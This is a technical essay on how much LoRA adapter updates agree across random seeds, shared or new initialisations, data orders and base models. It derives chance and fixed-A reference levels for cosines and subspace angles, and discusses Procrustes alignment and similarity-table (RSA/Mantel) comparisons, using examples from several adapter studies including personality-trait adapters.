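Some LoRA methods rely on the observation that A matrices from different tasks look alike. HydraLoRA (2024) trains one A for all tasks and gives it several B matrices. FedSA-LoRA (2025) is a method for federated fine-tuning, in which several clients train on private data and a server combines their results. Its clients share only their A matrices. According to Ban and Ji, both papers attribute the similarity of the A matrices to shared knowledge.

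Ban and Ji tested this reading with rank-8 adapters on the query matrices of LLaMA2-7B. In the runs described earlier, which had different starting weights, the A matrices had little in common even on the same task. But when a classification run and a summarisation run used the same seed for A, their trained A matrices were highly similar. If the similarity came from shared knowledge, A matrices trained on the same task should have been more alike than those trained on different tasks.

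Ban and Ji also compared each factor after the second step of summarisation training with the same factor at the end. They started from the second step because B is zero before training. A hardly changed, and its columns changed more in length than in direction, while B changed a great deal. The seed comparison gave the same result in a federated version with two clients, each with 1,493 examples of different kinds of task. A repeat on Qwen2-7B covered only the changes during training, so the seed result comes from only one base model.

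Sharing A can still be a good engineering choice, since adapters with a frozen random A perform well, but A doesn't hold most of the transferable content. When Ban and Ji had eight clients share B instead of A and tested every client on all eight tasks, their average word-overlap score against the reference answers rose from 44.3 to 66.3.

The experiment leaves open whether the small learned part of A contains anything that recurs. Comparing whole A matrices can't answer this, because the random starting values are much larger than the learned part. An analyst who saved the starting matrix A₀ can instead compare the row spaces of A − A₀ between runs. These row spaces do not depend on the choice of C, as long as the same C applies to both A and A₀. A match would show that training changed A in the same directions in both runs, though the change might be too small to affect the model's output.

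Zhu and colleagues had earlier run a similar comparison on RoBERTa-large, a 355-million-parameter language model, using tasks from the GLUE benchmark. They trained adapters with five seeds on paraphrase detection, then trained adapters for paraphrase, entailment, sentence similarity and grammatical acceptability, once from shared starting weights and once from different ones. Their A matrices also matched only when the starting weights were shared. Their B matrices were similar only within a task, whereas Ban and Ji found B agreement across tasks too.

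Both studies measure similarity by subspace overlap, so the measure doesn't explain their disagreement, but the tasks may. Ban and Ji took classification and summarisation examples from one instruction dataset and put them in the same prompt template, so both runs had to learn some of the same format. GLUE tasks have different label sets and separately trained output layers. Agreement between B matrices is evidence about a dataset's content only if it exceeds the agreement between runs on different datasets, as it does for Zhu and colleagues' adapters.

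Zhu and colleagues then reversed the usual start, with A at zero and B random. The pattern of similarity largely reversed too, so the factor that starts random reflects the seed. Average GLUE scores differed by less than 0.2 points. A and B are still not fully interchangeable. At rank 8, with the random factor frozen, training only B gave an average of 87.4, and training only A gave 85.1. The A matrices learned from the reversed start were also less similar across seeds than the B matrices learned from the usual start. An analyst should therefore check how the adapter was initialised before applying the rule that A reflects the start and B reflects the data.

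### Changing only the data order

Neither study repeated training with the same starting weights and the same data in a different order. The persona-curvature project, which trained the 134 personality adapters discussed earlier, did include such reruns in an earlier set of 100. The main source is the persona-curvature wiki (2026), a working document that the AI model Claude compiled in September 2026 from the project's code, result files and chat transcripts. It is best read as a detailed lab notebook, with claims labeled as current, unconfirmed or withdrawn and a record of where the project reversed itself.

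persona-curvature wiki's *The 100-trait sweep on Qwen2.5-3B* describes the earlier set. The traits came from a 1992 list of 100 adjectives by the psychologist Lewis Goldberg. For each one, a language model wrote pairs of replies, one expressing the trait and one suppressing it. The project then trained a rank-16 adapter on each trait's pairs with direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the other. Every trait used the same 214 prompts in the same order, and an automatic check confirmed that A was identical bit for bit at the start. The project discarded 16 per cent of its data to get a common set of prompts, because differences in prompts could otherwise have passed for differences between traits.

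Second runs for five traits, including "warm" and "anxious", changed only the data order. The two updates for the same trait had an average cosine similarity of 0.855, compared with 0.099 for updates for different traits. If each update consists of a part common to both orders and an unrelated part specific to its own order, the common part accounts for 85.5 per cent of the squared norm.

Order effects made up about 17 per cent of the squared distance between traits, which matters when interpreting the weaker directions. In a principal component analysis of the 100 adapters, the first four components explained 22.8, 14.5, 9.7 and 6.1 per cent of the variance, and the fifth explained 3.1. The project interpreted only the first four, because variation between reruns could plausibly produce components as small as the fifth. Data-order reruns are useful for setting this cutoff even if the seed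 itself is of no interest, and they take little compute.

The same project also shows why diagonal comparisons fail. When it retrained the traits from new A matrices, the same-trait cosine was only about 0.013, while different traits trained from a shared start had a cosine of 0.099. Comparing these values would make two versions of "warm" look less alike than "warm" and "anxious".

The 0.855 figure comes from only five traits and one recipe. The recipe's learning rate was later judged to be about ten times too high, and the reruns were never repeated at a lower rate, which might make the adapters more or less sensitive to data order. A reproducible update can also have a weak effect. In blind comparisons with the base model's replies, a judge picked the adapter's reply 67 per cent of the time, and 34 of 105 adapters did not convincingly beat chance.

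### When a shared start is useful

A shared start gives all the adapters common coordinates. If A barely moves, row 5 of A is almost the same vector in every run, so column 5 of B has the same role in every run. The columns can then be compared one by one, because the free choice of C no longer prevents it. A shared start is therefore suitable for measuring the effect of data order, comparing datasets, and averaging adapters by averaging their B matrices.

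All of this depends on A staying close to its starting values. In the 134-adapter set on Qwen3.5-4B, A moved by 1.5 per cent of its norm during preference training, according to the persona-curvature wiki's *Weight-space geometry*. *Personality in weight space* reports a movement of 1.46 per cent for a further set of adapters. In a second training stage, on text the model generated itself, A moved by about 10 per cent, and the project treats comparisons of those adapters as less secure.

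A drift of 10 per cent of a matrix's norm can turn a single row considerably if the movement is concentrated there. In a rank-64 matrix with rows of equal length, each row has one eighth of the matrix's norm. If all the movement fell on one row, a 10 per cent drift would be 80 per cent of that row's length and could turn it by up to 53 degrees. A 1.5 per cent drift would be 12 per cent of the row's length and could turn it by at most 7 degrees. Anyone comparing individual columns should therefore check the drift row by row.

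In *When Does Subspace Direction Matter for LoRA*, Subedi, Shen and Zhao (2026) report that the norm of A stayed within 5 per cent of its starting value early in training. This is weaker evidence of low drift, because a matrix can rotate without changing its norm.

Reruns from a shared start cannot show whether an input direction would recur with a new random draw of A. Suppose the task requires a response to one input direction, g. An adapter with a nearly fixed A can respond only to the part of g that lies in the space spanned by A's rows. For BERT-base, a small language model of width 768, Subedi and colleagues calculate that a random rank-8 start captures about 1 per cent of the squared signal that separates the classes. The direction the adapter responds to would then have a cosine of only about 0.1 with g. Every rerun from the same A would produce this distorted version of g and respond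 most strongly to the same passages, so the direction would replicate very well even though it is mostly a product of the random draw.

*Weight-space geometry of the 134-adapter zoo* similarly warns that the project's own directions are valid only for the starting weights that produced them.

### When a new start changes what the adapter learns

So far, new starting weights have mainly changed the coordinates in which an adapter represents what it learned, but they can also change how well it learns. Subedi and colleagues compared random starting weights with ones computed from the base model's activations on the training examples. Their method beat ordinary LoRA in 29 of 30 BERT settings with few labelled examples. The gain tended to be larger when the starting subspace captured more of the class-separating signal, with a correlation of 0.93 across seven tasks. On the best-aligned task,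 the computed starting weights captured 84 per cent of that signal.

The advantage was largest when the model's width was more than about ten times the number of examples, and it shrank as the number of labels grew. With 16 examples and a width of 768, the ratio is 48. This is only indirect evidence about ordinary seed changes, since two random starts both capture about 1 per cent of the signal and should differ far less than a random start and a computed one. The method also changes the learning rates and adjusts A partway through training. Still, a test on a few dozen examples needs more starts than a test on thousands, because a direction may fail to recur just because one run had less useful inputs.

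*SeedLoRA* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) found that adapters trained on the same task with different seeds often had complementary strengths. Merging them gave better results in mathematical reasoning, code generation and instruction following than using any one alone. If two runs are good at different problems, a direction that appears in only one of them may reflect a real difference in what they learned. A recurrence test should therefore record each adapter's performance on individual examples as well as its average score, since two adapters with equal averages can succeed on different examples.

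## How much agreement to expect between different random starts

If an analyst retrains an adapter from a new random A and gets an update cosine of 0.02, whether that is high or low depends on two reference levels. The chance level is the cosine expected between unrelated random matrices, which is zero. The fixed-A reference is the cosine two runs would give if they received identical gradients through different A matrices that hardly moved. It is about r/d, often less than 0.01. A cosine of 0.02 is therefore far above chance and may be as high as a perfect replication could get. Single directions, subspaces and principal angles have their own reference levels, and calculating them changes some published conclusions.

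### Random vectors and random updates

The cosine between a fixed unit vector and a random one in d dimensions averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√d, which is 0.020 at a width of 2,560 and 0.016 at 4,096. This is because, if we rotate the coordinates so that the fixed vector lies along the first axis, the cosine is the first entry of the random vector. The squares of its d entries add up to 1, so each square averages 1/d. This chance level applies to a pair chosen in advance. It is higher when we search for the best match. At width 2,560, the largest absolute cosine between one vector and 64 random candidates averages about 0.05.

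The cosine between whole random updates varies much less. For updates with d_out outputs and d_in inputs, its standard deviation is 1/√(d_out × d_in), whatever the rank. For a square layer of width 4,096 that is 0.00024. Averaging over modules narrows the spread further, to about 0.00002 for the 224 modules in Pulici and colleagues' Wikipedia adapters. The lowest cosine among their 11,175 pairs of adapters was 192 standard deviations above zero, even though each adapter had learned a different article. A cosine above chance therefore shows only that the updates are not random matrices.

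### Random subspaces

Two random k-dimensional subspaces of a d-dimensional space have an expected overlap of k/d. This is because projecting a vector onto a random k-dimensional subspace keeps k/d of its squared length on average, and the overlap is the average of that fraction over k perpendicular unit vectors that span the other subspace. For 64 dimensions in 2,560, the expected overlap is 0.025, with a standard deviation of about 0.0005. On the square-root scale that Pulici and colleagues use, the chance level is 0.158. If the subspaces have different dimensions and the analyst divides by the smaller one, the chance level is the larger dimension divided by d.

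The individual angles vary much more than their average. *Multivariate analysis and Jacobi ensembles* (2008) gives the exact distribution of their squared cosines, which is a standard one in random matrix theory. *Principal angles between random subspaces and polynomials in two free projections* (2021) derives the form it approaches when d grows and the ratio c = k/d stays fixed. In that limit the smallest angle settles at a definite value:

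cos θ_min ≈ 2√(c(1 − c)).

With c = 0.025, the cosine is 0.31 and the angle is about 72 degrees. Two unrelated 64-dimensional subspaces contain a pair of directions whose cosine is about 16 times that of a typical random pair. An analyst who reports the best-aligned pair from two subspaces would get 0.31 by chance.

For low ranks the limit is only approximate, and simulating the angles is easier than looking up the exact formula:

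```
U, _ = np.linalg.qr(rng.standard_normal((d, k)))
V, _ = np.linalg.qr(rng.standard_normal((d, k)))
cosines = np.linalg.svd(U.T @ V, compute_uv=False)
angles  = np.degrees(np.arccos(cosines))
```

Comparison with chance also changes how to interpret the rest of Prasanth K's angle results. He found that 66 per cent of the angles between his 256-dimensional adapter and base-model subspaces exceeded 70 degrees, his threshold for near-orthogonality, but 75 per cent would exceed it if the subspaces were random. None of his angles fell below 20 degrees, which would also be true of random subspaces, whose smallest angle is about 59 degrees.

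As a check, he repeated the calculation with other values of k and found that the mean stayed within 2 degrees of the original. He took this as a sign of robustness. The chance level, however, moves a good deal:

| k | Mean angle, random subspaces | Mean angle, Prasanth K |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 83.5° | 71.7° to 75.7° |
| 128 | 80.7° | 71.7° to 75.7° |
| 256 | 76.6° | 73.7° |
| 512 | 70.6° | 71.7° to 75.7° |

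At k = 64, Prasanth K's subspaces were 8 to 12 degrees closer together than random ones, and at k = 512 they were slightly further apart. The leading adapter features therefore share more with the leading base-model features than chance would produce, which is close to the opposite of his conclusion. Some of this agreement may be uninteresting, because activations vary far more along some directions than others, and any two sets of features that describe them will tend to cover the high-variance ones. He proposes comparing two sparse autoencoders trained independently on the base model, which would be a better reference than random subspaces.

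### The fixed-A reference

The first step of plain gradient descent gives an update proportional to GAᵀA, where G is the full-weight gradient. If A stays fixed, later steps add terms of the same form, so G can stand for the sum of the gradients over the run. For a random A, AᵀA is close to a multiple of P, the projection onto the r-dimensional space that A's rows span. Averaged over random draws of A, P is (r/d) times the identity matrix, where d is the layer's input width.

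Now give two runs the same G but independent projections P₁ and P₂, and write M = GᵀG:

```
<GP1, GP2>  =  tr(P1 M P2)     averages  (r/d)² tr(M)
||GP1||²    =  tr(P1 M P1)     averages  (r/d)  tr(M)

cosine  ≈  (r/d)² tr(M) / ( (r/d) tr(M) )  =  r/d
```

Each run keeps a random part of the gradient's input side, and the parts kept by two runs barely overlap. Pulici and colleagues give this derivation and calculate an expected agreement of 0.0020 for their rank-8 adapters on matrices with 4,096 inputs and 0.0006 on those with 14,336. The average over all modules is 0.0018.

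This r/d is also the chance level for subspace overlap, so the two are easy to confuse. Personality in weight space reports, in *Geometry*, a cosine of 0.018 between rank-64 adapters trained on the same trait with different seeds, and explains it as the expected overlap of two random rank-64 subspaces. With 2,560 inputs, that overlap would be 0.025. But random updates have an expected cosine of zero, and a cosine of 0.025 is expected only if both runs had the same gradient. If their gradients had a cosine of ρ, the expected update cosine would be ρ × r/d. The reported 0.018 therefore suggests that ρ was about 0.7, which is substantial replication.

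The estimate is rough because the derivation assumes plain gradient descent, and most people train with Adam. Adam's first step keeps only the sign of each entry in B's gradient. If training continued this way with A fixed, the reference would fall to 2/π of its value, about 0.64 r/d, which is 0.016 for the personality adapters.

The reference r/d is also an average. If G has one dominant input direction, the cosine for a single module scatters around r/d by about 1/√d. For r = 8 and d = 4,096, that scatter is eight times r/d, so a single module can easily show a negative cosine between two runs that learned the same thing. Averaging over many modules and several pairs of seeds reduces the scatter.

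The assumption that A stays fixed is the one that fails most often. A's gradient is proportional to BᵀG. Since B is roughly proportional to −GAᵀ, each step adds a multiple of AM to A and turns its rows towards the input directions in which G is strongest. Those directions come from the data and the base model, so they are the same in both runs, and the two A matrices become more alike.

Very little movement is enough. Suppose G has one dominant input direction v, and training multiplies A's component along v by a factor g. The expected cosine then becomes

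g²(r/d) / (1 + g²(r/d)).

A random A has about 1/√d of its norm along any one direction, or 1.6 per cent at width 4,096. Doubling its component along v therefore moves A by only 1.6 per cent of its norm, but for r = 8 it raises the cosine from 0.002 to 0.008. A movement of 10 per cent, all of it along v, would give a cosine of about 0.10. These are extreme cases, because movement spread over many directions raises the cosine less. But they mean that the small drifts in A reported in the previous section don't guarantee a cosine near r/d.

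### Why an output direction can recur when the update does not

At rank 1, A is a single random vector a, and B is a single vector b that is proportional to Ga after the first step. The sign of b is random because a and −a are equally likely starting vectors, and swapping them reverses b. The update baᵀ stays the same because both factors change sign. The signed cosine between two runs' b vectors therefore averages zero however well the direction replicates, so a test should use the squared or absolute cosine.

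For two independent starts, the squared inner product of the b vectors averages tr(M²) and the squared length of each averages tr(M), in suitable units. This gives

expected squared cosine ≈ tr(M²) / (tr M)² = (σ₁⁴ + σ₂⁴ + …) / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)²,

where the σ's are the singular values of G. If G has q equally strong directions, the result is 1/q. If a single direction carries the whole gradient, the result is 1, and b recurs exactly.

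For a gradient with singular values 3, 1, 1 and 1, the formula gives 84/144, or 0.58, while the plain average over pairs of runs is 0.38. The formula's result is higher because it divides one average by another, which gives extra weight to pairs with long b vectors. A b vector is long when a happens to line up with the gradient's leading direction. When one singular value dominates, simulating random a vectors is safer than using the formula.

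At rank 1, the cosine between two updates is the cosine between their b vectors times the cosine between their a vectors. If the b vectors match perfectly but the a vectors are random, the update cosine at width 4,096 is typically within 0.016 of zero, so comparing only the updates would miss a perfect replication of the output direction.

Higher ranks make the output direction easier to recover, because each column of B is a different random mixture of G's columns and singular value decomposition can pick out what the mixtures share. *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues, 2026) reports this in rank-32 adapters that trained Qwen3-4B on a stronger model's solutions to mathematics problems. Between two seeds at the lowest learning rate, the cosine was 0.07 for the full updates, 0.99 for the leading output directions and 0.07 for the leading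 input directions. Averaging the two updates raised the loss by only 0.004, so the runs had found in effect the same solution.

Before they varied the seed, Nikolich and colleagues compared adapters trained with different loss functions from one shared start. Except under preference optimisation (DPO), the adapters' input directions had cosines of 0.94 to 1.00, which at first suggested that nearly all the methods responded to the same inputs. The drop to 0.07 under a new seed indicates that most of this agreement came from the shared A.

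The leading output direction varied with the type of training. DPO's had an average absolute cosine of only 0.11 with those of the other methods, so the 0.99 between seeds can't be explained by all fine-tuning of Qwen3-4B producing the same direction. However, DPO also used a tenth of the learning rate and far fewer training examples, and either could have contributed to the difference.

Updates can also be strong when the cosine between them is low. In Ying and colleagues' brain-response adapters, the cosine between seeds was 0.026, but the largest singular value of an update was 60 to 80 per cent of the frozen matrix's. The adapters were also nearly interchangeable. Connecting one seed's adapter to the output layer trained with another seed lowered a score of about 0.326 by 0.0012.

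### Same base model or a different one

In *Backbone-Specific LoRA Geometry*, Kawamoto, Watanabe and Kera (2026) measured how the cosines between adapter updates depend on the base model and the task. They used seven versions of the image-and-text model CLIP that share an architecture but were pretrained separately. For each version, they trained rank-16 adapters on eight image-classification tasks with three seeds per task, for a total of 168 adapters.

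| Base model | Task | Pairs | Mean update cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | 168 | 0.424 |
| Same | Different | 1,764 | 0.0142 |
| Different | Same | 1,512 | 0.0002 |

Their explanation for the positive cosines within one base model is that every run on a given task begins with the same full-batch gradient, g, because B starts at zero. If we treat g as constant and write the whole update as one long vector τ, the loss changes by g·τ to first order. This quantity starts at zero, and gradient descent on A and B can only lower it, so it ends up negative whatever the starting A. Every run's update therefore has a positive component along −g. The average of the normalised updates over random starts is then a nonzero vector μ, and the expected cosine between two independent runs is ‖μ‖², which is positive.

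This argument establishes the sign of the average but not its size. Individual pairs can still have negative cosines. The proof also assumes idealised gradient descent with a constant gradient, but the experiments used a version of Adam. The measured 0.424 is about 20 times the fixed-A reference of 16/768, or 0.021. If the fixed-A calculation is even roughly right for these adapters, the A matrices must have moved a long way towards common input directions.

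Cosines between adapters trained on different base models vanish for a reason unrelated to what the adapters learned. An attention head uses query and key vectors only through their inner products, so reordering the entries of both vectors in the same way, or flipping the signs of matching entries, leaves the model's output unchanged. Value vectors can be rearranged in a similar way. Separately pretrained models end up with arbitrary choices among these equivalent arrangements, and an adapter's output directions follow its base model's arrangement. If the arrangements are independent and uniformly random, the expected cosine is zero because positive and negative products cancel.

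Kawamoto and colleagues also calculated how far the cosines of individual pairs should scatter around zero. The predicted mean squared cosine was 1.17 × 10⁻⁶ and the measured one was 1.28 × 10⁻⁶, so typical cosines were around 0.001 in size. This agreement is good evidence for the explanation. The prediction would not apply to two models descended from one checkpoint, because their arrangements are not independent. A recurrence test should keep the base model fixed, because two adapters on separately pretrained models can do the same job and still have a cosine of zero.

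The 0.0142 average for different tasks on one base model may partly reflect shared starts, because in a third of the pairs both runs used the same seed and so may have started from the same A. A second experiment avoided this problem by comparing each adapter only with reference adapters that had other seeds and other tasks. Using the average cosine from these comparisons, Kawamoto and colleagues correctly identified the base model of all 168 adapters. Some alignment therefore survives a change of both start and task, and it is specific to the base model.

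An adapter retrained on the same task can be hard to tell from the original. Kawamoto and colleagues mixed several adapters into one compressed update and tried to detect whether a particular adapter was in the mixture. Detection was perfect when the comparison mixtures left that adapter out. When they contained an independent rerun in its place, the best method found only 52 per cent of the true cases at a threshold meant to allow 5 per cent false alarms.

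### Agreement above the reference without shared content

Two adapters can exceed r/d even when they learned different content. Pulici and colleagues trained each of their Wikipedia adapters for 500 steps on an article and eight questions about it, with rank-8 factors on seven matrices in every layer. Adapters that learn different articles cannot have identical gradients, so with A fixed, the cosines between them should have been below the reference of 0.0018. They averaged 0.0066, nearly four times the reference, and all fell between 0.004 and 0.013.

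Pulici and colleagues infer that the A matrices moved towards shared input directions. This is plausible because, by the calculation above, a shift of about 1.5 per cent of A's norm along a single common direction would account for the whole excess. All the adapters were trained with the same instruction template on the same kind of task, extracting answers from a supplied text, so they had plenty to learn in common besides the articles.

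The similarity between two adapters' articles explains little of the variation in their subspace overlap. The correlation was 0.122, which accounts for about 1.5 per cent of the variance. It is still larger than chance would explain. When Pulici and colleagues randomly reassigned the articles among the adapters 10,000 times, the observed correlation was 4.4 standard deviations above the mean of the shuffled results. They shuffled adapters instead of pairs because 11,175 pairs made from 150 adapters are not independent observations. The ten pairs from a five-run seed test are not independent either.

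### The four neuroticism adapters reconsidered

persona-shattering-lasr's developers called their four neuroticism adapters independent solutions because the updates were nearly orthogonal. They list cosines and principal angles, which can now be set beside reference levels for rank 4 and a width of 4,096:

| | Between the four seeds | Against the opposite trait | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update cosine | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0 by chance, 0.001 with A fixed |
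| Mean principal angle | 56° | 79° | About 88° for random subspaces |

The developers don't specify whether the angles compare input or output subspaces, but the random value is close to 88 degrees for both. The reruns agree far more than unrelated adapters would, by both angle and cosine. The cosine is about 120 times the fixed-A reference, so the four runs must also have moved their A matrices in similar directions. The developers also list a distance of about 1.33 between updates from different seeds, but it adds no evidence, because two updates of equal length with a cosine of 0.12 are always √(2 − 0.24), or 1.33, times that length apart.

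What the adapters learned was not independent, although it is fair to say that the developers trained them independently. An analyst who treated what they learned as independent would discard a direction that had recurred.

Much of what recurs across seeds may have nothing to do with neuroticism. If the opposite adapters had learned only the reverse of the same direction, their cosine with the neurotic ones would be negative, but it is positive. Suppose every update contains a common part, such as the reply format, and a trait part that points the opposite way in the two sets. Let these make up fractions c and t of the squared length, with the remainder unrelated between runs. The cosine is then c + t = 0.12 within a set and c − t = 0.03 between sets, so c = 0.075 and t = 0.045. On these assumptions, more than 60 per cent of what the four seeds share would be unrelated to the trait.

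That split is only illustrative, because an adapter that reduces neuroticism is not necessarily the exact opposite of one that increases it. The four opposite-trait comparisons may also include a pair with the same starting A, which would inflate the 0.03. Training a set of neutral adapters with the same format and new seeds would make it possible to measure the common part directly.

### Comparing a result with the right reference

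The measured cosines in these studies range from slightly below the fixed-A reference to more than a hundred times above it:

| Adapters | What the runs share besides the base model | r/d | Mean cosine | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personality in weight space, rank 64 | Trait | 0.025 | 0.018 | 0.7 |
| Pulici and colleagues, rank 8 | Template only | 0.0018 | 0.0066 | 3.7 |
| Nikolich and colleagues, rank 32, lowest learning rate | Data | 0.0125 | 0.07 | 6 |
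| Nikolich and colleagues, rank 32, highest learning rate | Data | 0.0125 | 0.36 | 29 |
| Kawamoto and colleagues, rank 16 | Data | 0.021 | 0.424 | 20 |
| persona-shattering-lasr, rank 4 | Data | 0.001 | 0.12 | 120 |

A higher ratio does not mean that a study's adapters replicated better. Adapters trained on the same trait have the lowest ratio, while the Wikipedia adapters have a higher one despite having no article in common. Much of the difference probably comes from how far A moved, which was very little in the personality project. Nikolich and colleagues provide the cleanest comparison because they changed only the learning rate. Increasing it a hundredfold raised the cosine between seeds from 0.07 to 0.36 on the same data.

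A cosine from another study is therefore a poor standard for judging a new result. The fixed-A reference helps identify when a small cosine is compatible with full replication, but it cannot separate the claimed content from everything else the runs learned. Separating them requires a comparison with null adapters that have the same rank, learning rate and number of steps, each started from its own random A.

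## Aligning runs and comparing arrangements

When a new random start has changed the adapters' coordinates, an analyst with many adapters can still compare the runs in two ways. They can look for a rotation that maps one run's adapters onto the other's, or ignore the coordinates and check whether the same adapters are neighbours in both runs. Rotation is better known, but it is usually the wrong method for adapters on one frozen model.

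### Orthogonal Procrustes

Orthogonal Procrustes finds the rotation, with a reflection if that helps, that brings one set of points as close as possible to another. Suppose n adapters exist in both runs and k numbers describe each one, for example its scores on the leading k principal components. Put run 1's numbers in the rows of X and run 2's in the rows of Y, with the same adapter in the same row. Then:

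1. Subtract each column's mean from X and from Y.
2. Multiply them to get the k × k matrix M = XᵀY.
3. Take the singular value decomposition M = UΣVᵀ.
4. The best rotation is Q = UVᵀ, and XQ is run 1 expressed in run 2's coordinates.
5. Score the fit as (σ₁ + … + σₖ)² / (‖X‖² ‖Y‖²). This is the share of Y's variance that XQ reproduces after the best rescaling.

Here are three adapters in two dimensions:

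```
       1   0            0   1
X  =   0   1     Y  =  -1   0     M  =  -1  2     Q  =   0  1
      -1  -1            1  -1           -2  1           -1  0
```

Each adapter is perpendicular to its counterpart in the other run, so all three cosines between runs are 0. But the quarter turn Q rotates X exactly onto Y. The singular values of M are 3 and 1, and X and Y each have squared norm 4, so the fit is (3 + 1)²/(4 × 4) = 1.

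That perfect score is weak evidence, because a rotation in k dimensions has k(k − 1)/2 adjustable angles, and with few adapters, adjusting them can fit noise. If the coordinates in the example were random draws from a normal distribution, the average fit would still be 0.63. For six adapters in five dimensions, random coordinates would give about 0.57. When the number of adapters n is much larger than the number of dimensions k, the chance fit drops to roughly 0.72k/n, which is 0.03 for 134 adapters in five dimensions.

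Adding coordinates makes this worse. In the full space of weight updates, adapters that learned unrelated things are nearly perpendicular. A rotation can map any set of n perpendicular, equally long vectors exactly onto any other such set, however we pair them, so the fit is perfect even for a wrong pairing and can't be used as evidence of a match.

The remedy is to fit the rotation on some adapters and score it on others. With 40 traits, one could fit Q on 30 and check whether it maps the other ten close to their counterparts. The column means, principal components and any rescaling should also come from the 30 alone, or the held-out adapters will influence the fit. The 30 should also far outnumber the dimensions, since the data do not determine Q in directions that the fitted adapters do not span. Near-synonyms such as "warm" and "kind" should go on the same side of the split, because a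 held-out trait is a weak test if its near-synonym helped to fit the rotation.

The score should then be compared with a null distribution, built by shuffling which adapter in run 2 is paired with which in run 1 and repeating the whole procedure, including the fit, at least a thousand times. *Investigating LLM Personality in Weight Space* (2026), a draft report on the 134 personality adapters, uses a similar null, but it compares the adapters with the unmodified model's activations when a prompt describes each trait, rather than comparing two seeds. A rotation between five factor scores per trait on each side accounted for 74 per cent of the variance, against 4 per cent with the traits shuffled. Using principal components instead of factors lowered the fit to 54 per cent, so the choice of coordinates affected the fit far more than overfitting did.

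### Why two runs on one frozen model need no rotation

Like CKA, Procrustes ignores rotations. This is a drawback here because adapters on one frozen model already write into the same coordinates. If we rotated one adapter's outputs, the frozen layers after it would receive different inputs and the model would behave differently. Two output directions that match only after a rotation are therefore different directions. Procrustes would even match a shift towards "cautious" with a shift away from it, because a half turn maps one onto the other.

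With a new A matrix, the two runs also lose different parts of the gradient's input side, and a rotation can't recover them.

Separately trained models are different, and they also show that checking only the output side can mislead. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, trained sparse autoencoders on copies of the small language model Pythia-70m trained with different seeds. An autoencoder's encoder determines when each feature is active, and its decoder holds the direction that the feature adds. Between seeds, 98 per cent of features had a decoder match with a cosine above 0.5, and the best matches averaged more than 0.9. Yet an autoencoder from one seed reconstructed another seed's activations worse than a constant would have. A single Procrustes rotation, fitted on one batch of activations, restored explained variance to within 0.025 of its normal value.

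These results are hard to reconcile. McCann found that the rotation between seeds was indistinguishable from a random one, and a random rotation in 512 dimensions should leave best matches near 0.2, not 0.9. The decoders may have shared something that did not come from the models, such as their starting weights, which would be the shared-A problem again, so I would not rely on the 98 per cent figure.

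 The figure certainly did not show that the features worked in the other model.

EleutherAI, a research group, uses a stricter rule. It counts a feature as shared only if its encoder and decoder directions both have cosines above 0.7 with those of the same feature in the other autoencoder. By this rule, two independently trained autoencoders shared 53 per cent of their features. The rule also suits LoRA adapters, because a recurring column of B does not show whether the component responds to the same text in both runs.

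### Comparing tables of similarities

The factor r/d that shrinks cosines between runs cancels out within a run. Suppose all the adapters in a run start from the same A, and let cᵢⱼ be the cosine between the full gradients for adapters i and j. In the notation of the fixed-A calculation:

```
same A:         <Gi P,  Gj P >  ≈  (r/d)  tr(GiᵀGj)     cosine ≈ cij
different A:    <Gi P1, Gj P2>  ≈  (r/d)² tr(GiᵀGj)     cosine ≈ (r/d) cij
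```

Each run's table of cosines is therefore an estimate of the same underlying table, whatever the run's initial A. This holds only if all adapters within a run start from the same A. If each started from its own, every entry would shrink by r/d and could become too small to distinguish from noise.

To compare arrangements, compute the n × n table of update cosines within each run, take the entries above the diagonal, and correlate the two lists. Then shuffle the adapter names in one table and correlate again, many times over:

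```
iu  = np.triu_indices(n, k=1)
obs = np.corrcoef(T1[iu], T2[iu])[0, 1]
null = []
for _ in range(9999):
    p = rng.permutation(n)
    null.append(np.corrcoef(T1[iu], T2[np.ix_(p, p)][iu])[0, 1])
p_value = (1 + sum(x >= obs for x in null)) / 10000
```

The shuffle reorders rows and columns together, so it preserves each adapter's similarities and breaks only the pairing between runs. Neuroscientists call the comparison representational similarity analysis (RSA), and statisticians call the shuffle a Mantel test.

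The correlation has to exclude the diagonal, because every adapter has a cosine of 1 with itself in both tables, whatever it learned. For five adapters whose other cosines are pure noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, including the diagonal would give a correlation of about 0.95.

A shared component can also inflate the result if some adapters contain more of it than others, because those adapters then look similar to everything in both runs. Double-centring both tables, by subtracting row and column means as described earlier, removes much of this inflation. The number of adapters limits how small the p-value can be. Three adapters have only six orderings, so the p-value can't fall below 1/6, while five adapters have 120 orderings, which lowers the minimum to 1/120.

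### Does each adapter find its twin?

The identification test uses the small cosines between runs directly. It computes a retrained adapter's cosine with every original and checks whether the highest belongs to the adapter trained on the same data. With 134 originals, a random guess would be right once in 134 tries. The test needs no threshold for what counts as a large cosine, since a match at 0.018 is easy to identify if the other cosines are at 0.002. It does need originals with similar meanings, because picking "warm" out of a set that includes "kind" and "sympathetic" is much stronger evidence than picking it out of a set of adapters for arithmetic.

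Identification and arrangement can give different results. If every adapter in a run were perpendicular to every other, the tables would contain only noise and would not correlate, but each adapter could still be matched to its twin. In the quarter-turn example, the tables are identical, but no adapter has a positive cosine with its twin.

### The personality adapters from new starts

The persona-curvature project compared arrangements in both of its sets of adapters. The earlier set, on Qwen2.5-3B, covered 100 traits, each trained from three starts. According to the persona-curvature wiki, adapters for the same trait had average cosines of 0.0128, 0.0131 and 0.0124 across the three pairs of starts, against about 0.0016 for different traits. The tables of similarities between traits, each covering 4,950 pairs of traits, correlated at 0.9955, 0.9969 and 0.9967 across the same pairs of starts,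 and shuffling the trait names brought the correlation to about zero. The first three principal components explained 22.4, 14.2 and 9.7 per cent of the variance for one start, and the figures for the other two starts were within a percentage point of these.

For rank 16 and a width of 2,048, the fixed-A reference, r/d, is 0.0078, and the same-trait cosines were above it. The A matrices had probably moved towards common inputs, which would not be surprising, since the project later judged the learning rate ten times too high.

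In the later set, on Qwen3.5-4B, the project retrained adapters for 40 of the 134 traits with a new initialization and a new data order. *Full OCT persona replication*, another page of the wiki, lists a cosine of 0.0181 for the same trait and 0.0018 for traits from different Big Five factors. Each of the 40 retrained adapters had a higher cosine with the original adapter for its trait than with any of the other 133. Across the whole comparison, the lowest same-trait cosine was higher than the highest cosine between different traits, though only by 0.0001.

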